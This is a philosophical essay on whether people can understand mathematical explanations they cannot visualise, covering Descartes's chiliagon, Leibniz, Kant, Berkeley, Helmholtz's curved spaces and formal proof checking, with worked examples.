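# Whether humans can understand explanations they cannot visualise or intuitively represent

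## What it means to understand, to picture and to check

Mathematics and physics contain explanations that a trained person can follow line by line, even though nobody can picture what they describe or hold the whole of them in mind at once. Philosophers disagree about whether following such an explanation counts as understanding it. René Descartes raised a version of this question in the seventeenth century, using the example of a thousand-sided figure. Physicists argued over it in the 1920s, when quantum mechanics gave them correct predictions but no agreed picture of the atom. It arose again in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken needed a computer to prove a theorem about colouring maps.

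Artificial intelligence has since made the question practical. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) argues that machines now produce the parts of mathematics that can be counted (theorems, proofs and refutations), but that these were only ever by-products of the work, and its product is human understanding. Anyone who agrees needs to know what understanding is, and whether a person can still gain it when a machine supplies the finished proof.

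### Three obstacles

A person who says "I don't understand this" about a correct explanation may be unable to picture the thing, lack intuition for the concepts, or be unable to take in an argument of that length. People often confuse these problems, although solving one may not help with another.

To visualise something is to imagine or draw a picture that resembles it. Some arguments rely on pictures. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) gives an example from Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek geometry textbook. Euclid takes a triangle ABC, extends the side BC to a point D, and sets out to show that the outside angle ACD is larger than the angle at A. He marks the midpoint E of AC, draws a line from B to E, and continues it for the same distance again to a point F. The triangles ABE and CFE then match exactly, so the angle ACF equals the angle at A. Euclid must still show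 that ACF is smaller than ACD, but he cites no rule for this step. The reader sees from the drawing that the line CF runs inside the angle ACD.

Avigad, working with Edward Dean and John Mumma, analysed what readers see in the diagram in such steps. They see which points lie on which side of which line, and one can write those facts as rules that someone who had never seen the drawing could apply. Avigad concludes that there is "nothing special about diagrams", since the way people use written symbols is just as complex and mysterious.

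Lacking an intuition is a different problem from lacking a picture. An accountant can glance at a set of books and sense that something is wrong without picturing anything that resembles the company's finances. The accountant has an intuitive representation of them, which is a way of holding a thing in mind, pictorial or not, that allows a judgement without working through the steps. A student in the first week of abstract algebra has no such representation of a group (a set with one operation that obeys a few rules). The student can recite the definition and test an example against it, but has no idea what to expect of groups before doing the calculation. A picture may not help the student much. Avigad doubts that seeing more examples is enough either, and thinks that placing the concept in a wider theory matters at least as much.

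An argument can also be too long for one person to follow, even if every step is easy and every concept familiar. Avigad mentions satisfiability solvers, programs that settle some combinatorial problems by producing proofs that run to terabytes. At 300 words a minute, a person would need more than a thousand years without sleep to read one terabyte of plain text. Far shorter proofs can also be too hard to follow, because nobody can keep much in mind at once. Avigad compares reasoning to assembling a machine on a table, with more parts on nearby shelves and the rest in a warehouse. If the machine is made of modules, the worker can finish one, put it away and forget its insides. Mathematicians do this by splitting a proof into lemmas, smaller results that they prove once and then use. If an argument can't be split, they have to keep all of it in mind together.

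### What a formal proof is, and what checks it

Proofs in mathematics journals are mostly prose. Their authors skip steps, write "clearly", and rely on the reader's training. In a formal proof, the author writes out every inference under rules fixed in advance, so a machine can check it.

Take 2 + 2 = 4. Write S(n) for the number after n, so that 1 is S(0), 2 is S(S(0)), and 4 is S(S(S(S(0)))). Two rules govern addition:

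- Rule A: x + 0 = x
- Rule B: x + S(y) = S(x + y)

The proof takes three steps:

1. 2 + S(S(0)) = S(2 + S(0)), by rule B.
2. S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)), by rule B again, inside the bracket.
3. S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)), by rule A.

S(S(2)) is abbreviated as 4, so the proof is complete. (A stricter version would also cite the rule that allows swapping equals for equals inside a larger expression.) Checking the proof doesn't require knowing that S means "the number after". It only requires seeing whether the shape of each line fits the pattern of the rule beside it, which machines do very well.

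A proof assistant is a program in which people, and increasingly AI systems, write and check formal proofs. Examples include Lean and Rocq (formerly called Coq). Users rarely write out every elementary inference. They give larger instructions, such as "simplify both sides" or "treat the even and odd cases separately", and the program expands these into elementary inferences. A small core of the program, called the kernel, then accepts or rejects each one. It matters that the kernel is small, because it is the only part of the program that people have to trust. If the kernel is sound, a bug elsewhere in the program cannot make it accept an invalid proof, though the bug may block a valid one. People still have to read the formal statement of the theorem and decide whether it means what they intended.

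Many philosophers hold that an ordinary proof is correct when it warrants the belief that a formal one exists. Avigad finds this odd because formal proofs can be enormously long and a single error ruins them, so it is hard to see how a few pages of prose could warrant that belief. He answers that mathematicians get their confidence in a proof from understanding it rather than from checking it formally, but this leaves open how understanding provides that confidence.

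### Rival tests of understanding

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that following every step was far too weak a test of understanding. In *Science and Method* (1908), he wrote that some people understand a proof once they have checked that each of its syllogisms is correct, but that most want to know "why they are linked together in one order rather than in another". While the steps seem arbitrary, these readers do not think that they have understood. Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, quote the passage beside a similar one from 1950 by Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of French mathematicians, who treated the point as something that every mathematician knows.

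Hamami and Morris turn the complaint into an exact condition, which is that a person understands a proof when they have been able to rebuild the plan behind it. Their example is a proof that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. If n is even, with n = 2k, the expression equals 2(2k² + 3k). If n is odd, with n = 2k + 1, it equals 2(2k² + 5k + 2). Both results are even. A reader who understands the proof, rather than merely confirming the algebra, sees how one goal became two smaller goals and can reproduce the thinking that led there. The proposition is about evenness, so sorting the numbers by evenness is a sensible thing to try.

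Other philosophers focus on the experience of grasping something. McSweeney, in *Understanding in Science and Philosophy*, calls it "phenomenal understanding" and illustrates it with the well-known thought experiment about Mary, who has lived in a black-and-white laboratory and then sees a red rose. Mary may learn no new fact, but she understands what it is for a rose to be red in a new way. Most people who have struggled with mathematics will recognise something like this experience and say it was what they wanted.

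The feeling of understanding is a poor test of understanding, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) collects the reasons. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel warned in the 1960s that a poor explanation can completely satisfy a questioner, and conspiracy theories often do. The psychologist Frank Keil argues that people often believe they understand how pedals drive a bicycle, or how a helicopter gets its lift, when they are badly mistaken. Almost anyone can picture a bicycle, so being able to picture something doesn't prevent this mistake. Henk de Regt, whose theory of scientific understanding draws on the history of quantum physics, concludes that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Michael Friedman replied to Hempel that knowledge also has a psychological part, belief, yet few people infer that knowledge is merely subjective.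 So the feeling may well be part of understanding, but having it doesn't show that someone understands.

According to the ability account, understanding something means being able to explain it, predict with it, adapt it to a new case or perhaps rediscover it. Alison Hills developed a version in *Understanding Why* (2016), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises with a moral example. Suppose someone believes, purely on another person's word, that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. The whole belief may be true even if the person has only a dim sense of how the reason connects to the conclusion. This person lacks "cognitive control", the ability to work with that connection and draw a variety of further inferences from it.

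Hills adds that telling people things is a poor way to pass on understanding, because skills in general are not passed on that way. Some philosophers disagree, pointing out that when a late colleague says "traffic", the listener seems to understand the lateness at once. But the listener already knows a lot about traffic. Someone who hears that a kernel has accepted a proof receives unusually reliable testimony and learns that the theorem is true, but has no more control than before over why it is true.

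In Avigad's broader version, understanding a proof involves being able to justify each inference and to discover that proof and others like it. If a teacher is asked what it means for a student to understand complex analysis, the teacher will probably describe problems the student can solve and theorems the student can apply. For Avigad, a theory of mathematical understanding only has to describe such abilities accurately, regardless of whether they belong to a student, a neural network or a whole community of mathematicians. A community might therefore understand a very long proof, in the sense of being able to explain and adapt it, even if no single member could.

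Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa object that abilities alone do not separate understanding from ordinary knowledge, because even to know that a traffic light is red, a driver needs the ability to have noticed had it been green. That seems right, but it hardly shows that understanding and ordinary knowledge require the same abilities. Noticing a green light is much easier than repairing a proof after somebody has altered the theorem. Rote learning seems a harder case for an account based on abilities. A student can drill a set of problems and solve them all without, as teachers say, really understanding. Education researchers call this procedural knowledge and contrast it with conceptual knowledge, which students show when they apply a method in an unfamiliar setting. Avigad thinks that a rich enough description of abilities can cover this too, and applying a method in a new setting is itself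 an ability.

### One theorem, proved twice

Avigad gives an example small enough to try these tests on. The Greek mathematician Diophantus observed that 5 (2² + 1²) and 13 (3² + 2²) are both sums of two squares, and that their product, 65, is too (8² + 1² or 7² + 4²). In general, if x and y are each a sum of two whole-number squares, so is xy.

School algebra is enough to prove it. Let x = a² + b² and y = c² + d², and expand the brackets:

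xy = a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²

Subtract 2abcd and add it back, which changes nothing:

xy = (a²c² − 2abcd + b²d²) + (a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²)

Each bracket is now a perfect square:

xy = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

For 5 and 13, take a = 2, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2. Then ac − bd = 4 and ad + bc = 7, and 4² + 7² = 16 + 49 = 65.

The algebra is correct, but Avigad finds that it leaves the result mysterious. It seems to be luck that a single term, 2abcd, completes both squares.

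The other proof uses Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The number −i also squares to −1, and nothing in arithmetic distinguishes the two: replace i by −i throughout a correct calculation and it stays correct. For a Gaussian integer α = a + bi, call α′ = a − bi its conjugate. Because the replacement preserves calculations, the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates, (αβ)′ = α′β′. Now define the norm of α as N(α) = αα′. Multiplying out gives

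N(α) = (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² − b²i² = a² + b²

so being a sum of two squares and being the norm of a Gaussian integer are the same thing. Norms also multiply:

N(αβ) = αβ · α′β′ = αα′ · ββ′ = N(α)N(β)

Proving the theorem takes one more line. If x = N(α) and y = N(β), then xy = N(αβ), which is a sum of two squares.

The norm of 2 + i is 5, and the norm of 3 + 2i is 13. Multiplying the two complex numbers gives 6 + 4i + 3i + 2i² = 4 + 7i, whose norm is 16 + 49 = 65. The norm of 3 − 2i is also 13, and multiplying 2 + i by 3 − 2i gives 8 − i, whose norm is 64 + 1 = 65. Diophantus found two ways of writing 65 as a sum of two squares because conjugating one factor changes the product but not its norm.

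Both proofs consist entirely of symbols, and a proof assistant could check either, so the extra that the norms supply cannot be a picture. Mathematicians do draw the Gaussian integer a + bi as a point on a grid, a steps across and b steps up, and its norm is then the square of the point's distance from the centre. But the proof never uses the grid, and the method still works where the norm is not a distance. If √2 takes the place of i, the numbers a + b√2 all lie on the ordinary number line, replacing √2 by −√2 again preserves calculations, and the norm becomes a² − 2b². The same argument then proves that the product of two numbers of the form a² − 2b² also has that form. For instance, 7 = 3² − 2 × 1² and 17 = 5² − 2 × 2², and their product is 119 = 19² − 2 × 11².

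A reader who had understood the norms could have found that fact unaided, while one who had only expanded brackets would have to look for a new trick. Finding such facts unaided is just the sort of ability Avigad has in mind. Hamami and Morris's condition gives a less clear result, because the expansion does have a plan that a reader can reconstruct: anyone aiming for two squares will notice that each pair of terms lacks a middle term, and that 2abcd with opposite signs would supply both. So it seems possible to understand that proof quite well and still not see why the theorem is true.

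Wilkenfeld puts the difference another way in *Understanding as Compression*, where understanding means having a compact representation and being able to generate from it whatever else one needs. Someone who remembers only that norms multiply can forget the formula (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)² and recover it in seconds by multiplying a + bi by c + di. If this is right, even a very long proof may be understandable, provided that somebody can find a compact representation from which the rest follows.

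People cannot picture Descartes's thousand-sided figure, four-dimensional and curved spaces, or quantum mechanics, and blind mathematicians and people without mental images do without pictures. People lack an intuition for the concepts in superhuman chess programs and in the AI proofs that mathematicians later came to understand. Length is the obstacle in the four-colour theorem, in the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came out of work with AI in November 2026, and in an inference that the logician George Boolos devised.

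## Descartes's thousand-sided figure and Leibniz's symbolic thinking

The thousand-sided figure, or chiliagon, comes from the last part of the *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), where Descartes asks whether material things exist. He starts by distinguishing imagining a shape from understanding it. When he imagines a triangle, he understands that it has three sides and also sees them with the "inward vision" of his mind, as if they were in front of him. He understands just as easily that a chiliagon has a thousand sides, but he cannot see them in this way.

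When Descartes thinks of a chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides, he usually forms some image out of habit. The image is confused and would do equally well for a myriagon, which has ten thousand sides, so it doesn't help him work out how a chiliagon differs from other polygons. People can tell the two figures apart in thought even when they have the same image for both, so understanding a figure must be something other than having an image of it. Descartes can understand a pentagon without an image, and he can also picture its five sides and the space inside them, although picturing takes an effort that understanding does not.

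Descartes then argues that he would still be himself if he had no imagination, and that imagining probably depends on a body. A reader can reject both claims and still accept the argument about the chiliagon.

### What can be known without the image

Drawing the figure hardly helps, because it is almost indistinguishable from a circle. A regular chiliagon drawn inside a circle two metres across has sides about six millimetres long, and the middle of each side lies within five thousandths of a millimetre of the circle. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that nobody could judge by eye that each of its angles equals 1.996 right angles.

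Anyone can work it out, though. From one corner of the figure, draw a straight line to every other corner except the two next to it. That makes 997 diagonals, which cut the figure into 998 triangles. The angles of each triangle add up to 180 degrees, so the angles of the chiliagon add up to

998 × 180 = 179,640 degrees.

If the figure is regular, each angle is a thousandth of the total of 179,640 degrees, or 179.64 degrees. The angle can also be found from the turns made in walking once round the edge. The walker turns through 360 degrees in a thousand equal turns of 0.36 degrees, so each angle is 180 − 0.36 = 179.64 degrees.

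Counting the diagonals is just as easy. Each of the 1,000 corners has 997, but this counts every diagonal twice, once from each end, so there are

1000 × 997 / 2 = 498,500.

For the regular myriagon, the same reasoning gives angles of 179.964 degrees and 49,985,000 diagonals. The mental images of the two figures may be identical, but the myriagon has about a hundred times as many diagonals as the chiliagon.

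### Gassendi's objection

Pierre Gassendi, a French philosopher who traced all ideas back to the senses, was not persuaded. Antonia LoLordo writes that he and Descartes had been on good terms until then, but that Gassendi's objections were unsympathetic and Descartes's replies openly hostile. In their exchange, *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies*, which Jonathan Bennett put into modern English in 2006, Gassendi addresses Descartes as "Mind" and Descartes calls him "Flesh" in return.

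Gassendi holds that imagining and understanding are a single power, differing at most in degree. He argues that as someone goes from a triangle to a quadrilateral, a pentagon and so on, the picture gets more confused, but no different power takes over. With a chiliagon, the picture is so confused that people stop making the effort, and Descartes calls this confused state understanding. Gassendi allows that Descartes knows what the word "chiliagon" means, but he thinks this is only knowledge of a word and gives Descartes no better grasp of the angles than his blurred picture does.

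Descartes replies that people can demonstrate many properties of the chiliagon very clearly, which they could not do if they perceived it only confusedly or only as a word.

The arithmetic supports Descartes. A polygon with n sides has angles adding up to (n − 2) × 180 degrees and n(n − 3)/2 diagonals, and these formulas are as exact for a thousand sides as for five. If understanding were only a faint sort of picturing, it ought to fade as the picture does. Gassendi's remark about the meaning of the word still applies to a person who has learned the definition but can do nothing with it. On the ability account, that person understands very little about chiliagons. Descartes sometimes writes as if the definition were enough, but his reply depends on what people can demonstrate, which is a better test of understanding.

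LoLordo thinks Descartes and Gassendi disagreed mainly about method. Gassendi thought Descartes formed beliefs by inspecting supposedly innate ideas without establishing that those ideas correspond to reality. Descartes's reply about the chiliagon doesn't answer this complaint, because people can also demonstrate properties of things that could not exist.

### Leibniz on blind thinking

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz discussed the chiliagon in *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684). He writes that when he thinks about one, he doesn't always consider what a side, equality or a thousand is. He uses the words in place of those thoughts. He is only dimly aware of their meanings, but he remembers that he knows them and decides that he needn't explain them just then. Leibniz calls this blind or symbolic thinking, and finds it in algebra, arithmetic and "almost everywhere".

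Leibniz ranks knowledge by how far a person can spell it out. Knowledge of a thing is clear if it lets a person recognise the thing. It is distinct if the person can also list the marks that set the thing apart, as an assayer can with gold. Painters can often tell good work from bad without being able to list any such marks, so their knowledge is clear but confused. Knowledge is adequate if a person can also list the marks of those marks, and so on down to notions that have no parts. Leibniz isn't sure that humans have any perfectly adequate knowledge, though he thinks their knowledge of numbers comes close. Even adequate knowledge is intuitive, in his strict sense, only to the extent that the person can keep all the parts in mind at once. Nobody can do this with a complex notion, just as people can't with a long proof, so they have to use signs.

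Blind thinking therefore relies on memory, and this reliance had already troubled Descartes. In the Fifth Meditation, he says that he cannot doubt that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles while he is attending to the proof. Once his attention moves elsewhere, he only remembers having understood it, and he could come to doubt it if he did not know that God exists and is no deceiver. Gassendi answered that believers who are sure of Pythagoras's theorem give an indubitable demonstration as their reason, not God. He is right, but most of them will be remembering the demonstration rather than going through it. Leibniz has a more practical safeguard, which a formal proof satisfies. An argument should include every necessary premise and reach its conclusion by virtue of its form, as a correct calculation does.

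However, a definition can have the correct form and still contradict itself. Leibniz's favourite example is the fastest possible motion. Everybody understands the phrase, and most people would suppose they have an idea of the thing. But if a wheel turned with the fastest motion and one of its spokes were extended beyond the rim, the end of the spoke would move faster than a nail on the rim, so the nail's motion would not be the fastest. Leibniz concludes that people who use the phrase have no idea of such a motion, since nobody can have an idea of something impossible.

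Leibniz's example no longer works, because according to relativity nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, so there is a fastest motion. By his own standard he had left out a necessary premise, since he assumed without saying so that one can always lengthen the spoke and keep the wheel turning at the same rate. That assumption fails near the speed of light.

The warning itself was sound, and Leibniz applied it to the argument that God, being by definition the most perfect being, must have every perfection, including existence. He objected that this proves only that if God is possible, then God exists. He distinguished nominal definitions, which list enough marks to pick a thing out, from real definitions, which also show that the thing is possible. We can show that a thing is possible by breaking its notion down into parts already known to be possible and compatible, by explaining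 how to produce it, or by finding through experience that it exists, since whatever exists is possible.

The regular chiliagon passes this test easily. Mark a point every 0.36 degrees round a circle, join each point to the next, and the figure closes after a thousand steps. But suppose that someone defines a solid with a thousand identical triangular faces, each with equal sides, and with the same number of faces meeting at every corner. This sounds no stranger than a chiliagon, and a person can start proving things about it. A thousand triangles have 3,000 sides, and each edge of the solid joins two of them, so there are 1,500 edges. For any solid without holes, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2 (a cube gives 8 − 12 + 6). So this one has 2 + 1,500 − 1,000 = 502 corners. The thousand triangles also have 3,000 corners among them, so the number meeting at each corner of the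 solid must be

3,000 / 502 ≈ 5.976,

which is not a whole number. The solid is impossible.

These calculations looked just like the ones about the chiliagon until the last line. Descartes was right that demonstrating properties takes more than knowing what a word means. But if Leibniz is right, a person can correctly demonstrate a good deal about a thing without having any idea of it, because there is no such thing to have an idea of.

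### Kant and Berkeley on signs

Immanuel Kant thought that definitions and the analysis of concepts could not produce mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Philosophy of Mathematics*, he held that a mathematician has to construct a concept, which means exhibiting a priori the intuition that corresponds to it. By an intuition he meant an immediate representation of a single thing, not a hunch or Leibniz's complete grasp.

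Kant's example is the angle sum of a triangle. He argues that a philosopher will never find it by analysing the concepts of a line, an angle and the number three. A geometer draws a triangle, extends one side past a corner, and draws a line through that corner parallel to the opposite side. The two new angles outside the triangle equal its other two angles, and with the third they make up a straight line. The geometer has used only one triangle, but the proof doesn't depend on its lengths or angles, so the result holds for all triangles. Kant built a theory of space on such cases, and later geometers attacked that theory.

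The chiliagon looks awkward for Kant, since nobody can exhibit one to themselves as they can a triangle. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), however, he distinguishes an image from a rule for producing images. Five dots in a row are an image of the number five. To think of a thousand is to think of a method for producing such a row, because nobody could take in a thousand dots and check them against the concept. The instruction to mark a point every 0.36 degrees is a rule of the same sort. (Kant had better not insist on Euclid's straightedge and compass, as mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that these cannot divide a circle into a thousand equal parts.)

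How much this answer concedes depends on what an intuition is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute about that. Charles Parsons takes intuition to be something like perception, in which a thing is directly present to the mind, and a chiliagon is hardly present in that way. Jaakko Hintikka thinks an intuition only has to represent one individual, as when a logician writes "let P be such a figure", so a chiliagon is no harder to intuit than a triangle. Michael Friedman adds that the logic of Kant's time could not represent an infinity of objects, so mathematicians had to rely on intuition for something that modern logic can express in symbols.

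Kant had more difficulty with algebra. He calls the geometer's drawing of figures "ostensive" construction, and says that algebraists construct symbolically. To divide one magnitude by another, they combine the two symbols as the notation for division prescribes. They see the signs, which look nothing like the magnitudes. If arranging signs counts as constructing a concept in intuition, then so does writing out 2 + 2 = 4 with only S's and brackets, and it becomes hard to say which of Leibniz's claims Kant is denying. Kant does claim that mathematics has an advantage, because exhibiting a concept in intuition makes anything unfounded in it "instantly" obvious. But the calculation about the thousand-faced solid was visible from the start, and its contradiction was not obvious until the final division.

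George Berkeley, the Irish philosopher and bishop, wrote between Leibniz and Kant and required less of a sign for it to be useful than either did. In the *Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), he remarks that people mostly use names as algebraists use letters. Each letter stands for a quantity, but nobody has to think of that quantity at every step. Leibniz could have agreed with this. Berkeley then says that in arithmetic people attend to signs because "they direct us how to act with relation to things", and in *Alciphron* (1732) he concludes that a sign, such as the one for the square root of −1, can be useful even if nobody could form an idea of what it stands for.

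The Gaussian integers depend on that same sign. The proof that norms multiply used the rule i² = −1 and required no idea of what i might be. Leibniz would have wanted to know whether such a number was possible, and mathematicians eventually settled this. In the 1830s William Rowan Hamilton defined complex numbers as pairs of ordinary numbers, with a rule for multiplying them, so calculating with i can't lead to a contradiction unless ordinary arithmetic does. Algebraists had used i successfully since the sixteenth century, which fits Berkeley's view, but they had no proof that it was safe until somebody found a definition like Hamilton's.

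In *The Analyst* (1734), Berkeley argued that the useful results of the calculus of his day did not excuse its inconsistent use of signs. To find how fast x² grows, mathematicians increased x by a small amount o, worked out the change in x², and divided by o, which gave 2x + o. Then they dropped the o and kept 2x. The answer is right, but the method treats o as nonzero when dividing by it and as zero when dropping it.

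### Which position the chiliagon supports

The chiliagon supports Descartes's main point that a person can understand a figure without an image of it. It gives less support to his claim, in the reply to Gassendi, that we have a clear understanding of "the whole figure". A person can calculate that the figure has 498,500 diagonals without having a thousand sides in mind, whether as a picture or as a pure idea. Leibniz's account of words standing in for thoughts is closer to what happens. The calculation hardly concerns a shape, since it also gives the number of handshakes if a thousand people sit at a round table and each shakes hands with everyone except their two neighbours.

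The angle sum is more favourable to Kant, because it uses his construction with the parallel line, once for each of the 998 triangles. Most people also learn how to cut a polygon into triangles by looking at a drawing of a pentagon or a hexagon. Avigad's work on Euclid suggests that one could write down what they see as rules, and the drawing would then be a way of learning the proof rather than a part of it. But someone who had never seen a drawing of any polygon might not understand the rules. The chiliagon can't settle this, because everyone who has thought about it had seen polygons before.

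Poincaré wrote in 1900 that nobody can picture a chiliagon, yet we reason by intuition about polygons in general, which include the chiliagon. A person who has drawn a square, a hexagon and an octagon expects more sides to mean flatter corners, and would reject 90 degrees as the angle of a regular chiliagon without calculating anything. So people can represent the chiliagon intuitively even though they cannot picture it, which makes it a rather easy case. The square root of −1 was a harder case, and algebraists calculated with it for more than two centuries before anyone drew it as a point on a plane.

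## Four-dimensional and curved spaces

Alongside his theory of construction in intuition, Kant held that space is the form in which the human mind perceives everything outside itself. He thought that people know the properties of space independently of experience, and that Euclid's geometry describes those properties. In Kant's lifetime Euclid's geometry had no worked-out alternative. In 1829 the Russian mathematician Nikolai Lobachevsky published one, in which many lines through a given point can be parallel to another line, whereas Euclid allows only one. In 1854 Bernhard Riemann showed how to calculate with curved spaces and with spaces of any number of dimensions.

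A defender of Kant could accept all of these calculations, because they might be purely symbolic thinking and Euclidean space could still be the only space people can imagine.

### Helmholtz's visit to a curved world

The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued in *The Origin and Meaning of Geometrical Axioms* (1876) that people can imagine spaces other than Euclid's. He defined representing something to oneself as having "the power of imagining the whole series of sensible impressions" that one would receive from it.

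He starts with creatures that live in a surface and perceive nothing outside it. If the surface is a sphere, the angles of their triangles add up to more than 180 degrees. For instance, a triangle on a globe that runs from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way along the equator, and back to the pole has three right angles. These creatures would find that any two straightest lines meet, so they would have no parallels. They could reason as well as we do and still arrive at different axioms.

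We can easily imagine the situation of two-dimensional beings, because we only have to leave out a dimension. Nobody can step outside three-dimensional space to see whether it curves, so Helmholtz describes a curved space from within, using the example of a silvered garden globe. When a man walks away from the globe, measuring the ground with a ruler, his reflection shrinks. The reflected ruler shrinks too, so the man in the mirror counts the same number of centimetres as the real one and could not discover the distortion by measuring.

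The Italian mathematician Eugenio Beltrami had shown that Lobachevsky's space can be represented in a similar way inside an ordinary ball, if things shrink by a certain rule as they move away from the centre. This let Helmholtz work out what a visitor would see there. The most distant objects might appear a hundred feet away. As the visitor walked towards them, they would swell, more in depth than in width, while objects behind the visitor shrank. Two lines that looked parallel would turn out to diverge. In a space that curves the other way, like the surface of a sphere, light would travel all the way round, and the visitor would see the back of their own head behind everything else.

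Helmholtz concluded that people can imagine curved spaces, and that Euclid's axioms therefore do not come from the form of our intuition. He thought a curved world would only rearrange sensations we already have, but a fourth dimension would be "something perfectly new", which we can no more imagine than a person born blind can imagine colours.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* says he helped prove that Euclidean space is not the only space we can visualise. Whether he did depends on what visualising involves. Helmholtz gives a rule for producing a series of pictures, much like Kant's rule for producing a row of a thousand dots. Each picture on its own could show an ordinary Euclidean scene in which objects were swelling or shrinking. So a Kantian can reply that Helmholtz has imagined strange events in Euclid's space and has only calculated that they would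 also occur in Lobachevsky's.

Helmholtz thought that visitors to Lobachevsky's curved space would get used to its strangeness, just as people who start wearing spectacles misjudge distances at first but stop doing so within hours.

Virtual reality lets people move through simulated curved spaces. In *Human navigation in curved spaces*, Widdowson and Wang (2021) gave 24 people headsets that showed planets floating in space. Eight people explored a flat space, eight a spherical one, and eight a hyperbolic one, the kind Lobachevsky described. They travelled to one planet, turned, travelled to another, and then pointed to where they had started. Suppose someone goes 20 metres, turns 30 degrees to the right and goes another 10 metres. In flat space, the starting point is then about 160 degrees to their right. In the experiment's spherical space, which had a radius of 10 metres, it is more than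 50 degrees away from that direction.

People in the spherical space pointed back to their starting point as if the space were flat. On average, they were 27 degrees off the direction that would have been correct in flat space and 65 degrees off the actual direction. Another 12 people were told beforehand that the space was unusual and spent five minutes exploring it. They came within 3 degrees of the flat-space answer and missed the correct one by 27. They did no better in the second half of the session, after more than half an hour in the space.

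These results count against Helmholtz's comparison with spectacles, but they don't refute him, because he allowed a few hours for adjustment and nobody had told the participants that the space was curved. Widdowson and Wang add that even the experimenters, who knew the geometry of the space, had trouble making sense of the view without drawing diagrams. The results fit better with a remark by Poincaré in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902). He thought that beings with minds like ours, raised in a suitable world, might learn to locate things in a non-Euclidean space. But he thought that if we were moved to that world, we would go on fitting what we saw into Euclidean space, because we had already been educated in ours.

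### Reichenbach and Hahn on habit

By the 1920s curved space was part of physics, since Einstein's general theory of relativity explains gravity by the curvature of space and time. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who had attended Einstein's lectures in Berlin, took up Helmholtz's argument in *The Philosophy of Space and Time* (1928). He asked why Euclid's geometry seems unavoidable when we picture space.

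Reichenbach's answer is that the picture can be read in more than one way, because people bring to it a rule for deciding which lengths are equal, which they have learned from handling solid objects. Someone who looks at the man in the garden globe and applies the rule for our side of the mirror will see him shrink. If they instead accept the man's own ruler as the standard, so that its length is the same everywhere by definition, they will see a person of constant size in an oddly shaped space. Reichenbach thought that anyone who got used to the second standard could visualise a non-Euclidean space as well as a Euclidean one. Similarly, Greenland looks about as large as Africa on many world maps, and people who use these maps a lot learn to allow for the distortion.

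This answers the Kantian objection to Helmholtz, because the choice of standard now determines whether the events are strange ones in Euclid's space or normal ones in Lobachevsky's. However, it assumes that people can get used to the new standard, and the experiment in the spherical space suggests that they need more than exposure to do so.

Reichenbach also thought Helmholtz had given up on the fourth dimension too soon, and suggested representing it by colour. In his example, two bodies can collide only if they are in the same place and have the same colour, so flies shut in a red glass globe could escape by turning blue and flying through the glass. This shows at once why no ordinary box could hold a four-dimensional animal. The example is less helpful with rotation, because we can compare a height with a width by turning a ruler from upright to level, but we cannot turn a length into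 a difference of colour. Helmholtz had likewise pointed out that we cannot compare a difference in pitch with a difference in loudness.

The Viennese mathematician Hans Hahn thought that even plane geometry gave people reason to distrust intuition. In his lecture *The Crisis in Intuition* (1933), he collected cases where intuition had misled mathematicians. One was a continuous curve that has no tangent anywhere. People who imagine a curve expect it to have a direction at nearly every point, with perhaps a few sharp corners. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass had presented a counterexample defined by a formula, and Hahn described one that a person can start to draw.

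A curve can have no gaps and still have no tangent at any point. One such curve starts as a straight line that slopes upwards. Six shorter lines replace it, each a sixth as wide. They go up to half the height, down to the bottom, up to half, up to the full height, down to half, and up to the full height again. Each of the six is then replaced in the same way, with the pattern upside down for those that slope downwards, and the process continues without end. The pieces halve in height at each stage, so the changes become too small to see and the line settles on a curve without gaps. But the pieces also become a sixth as wide, which makes them three times as steep. After ten stages they are 59,049 times as steep as the original line. Near every point the curve zigzags more and more steeply, so it never settles on a direction that a tangent could have.

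Nobody can picture the finished curve, but it is not hard to understand why it has no tangent, and drawing the first two stages helps. Hahn's example shows that people shouldn't trust a picture to settle whether a tangent exists, but they can still use pictures to learn the construction.

Hahn concluded that what Kant called pure intuition is force of habit. He thought that if schools taught many-dimensional and non-Euclidean geometries as early as they teach Euclid's, people would stop calling them contrary to intuition.

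### A sphere that outgrows its box

Pictures can mislead in a similar way about higher dimensions. If a square of side 4 has a circle of radius 1 in each corner, a small circle fits in the middle and touches all four. By Pythagoras's theorem, the centre of the square is √(1² + 1²) = √2 from the centre of each corner circle. The corner circle takes up 1 of that distance, which leaves the small circle a radius of √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A cube of side 4 has room for eight spheres of radius 1, one in each corner. Their centres are √3 from the middle, so the sphere between them has a radius of √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

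The calculation can continue past three dimensions. A point in n-dimensional space is a list of n numbers, and its distance from the centre is the square root of the sum of their squares. The cube of side 4 contains every list in which each number lies between −2 and 2. It has 2ⁿ corners, and the unit spheres in them have their centres at the lists made up entirely of 1s and −1s. All of these are √n from the middle, so the central sphere has radius

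r = √n − 1.

The faces of the cube are 2 away from the middle, whatever n is.

| Dimensions | Radius of the central sphere | Share of the cube inside the corner spheres |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 52% |
| 4 | 1 | 31% |
| 9 | 2 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 2.16 | 0.2% |

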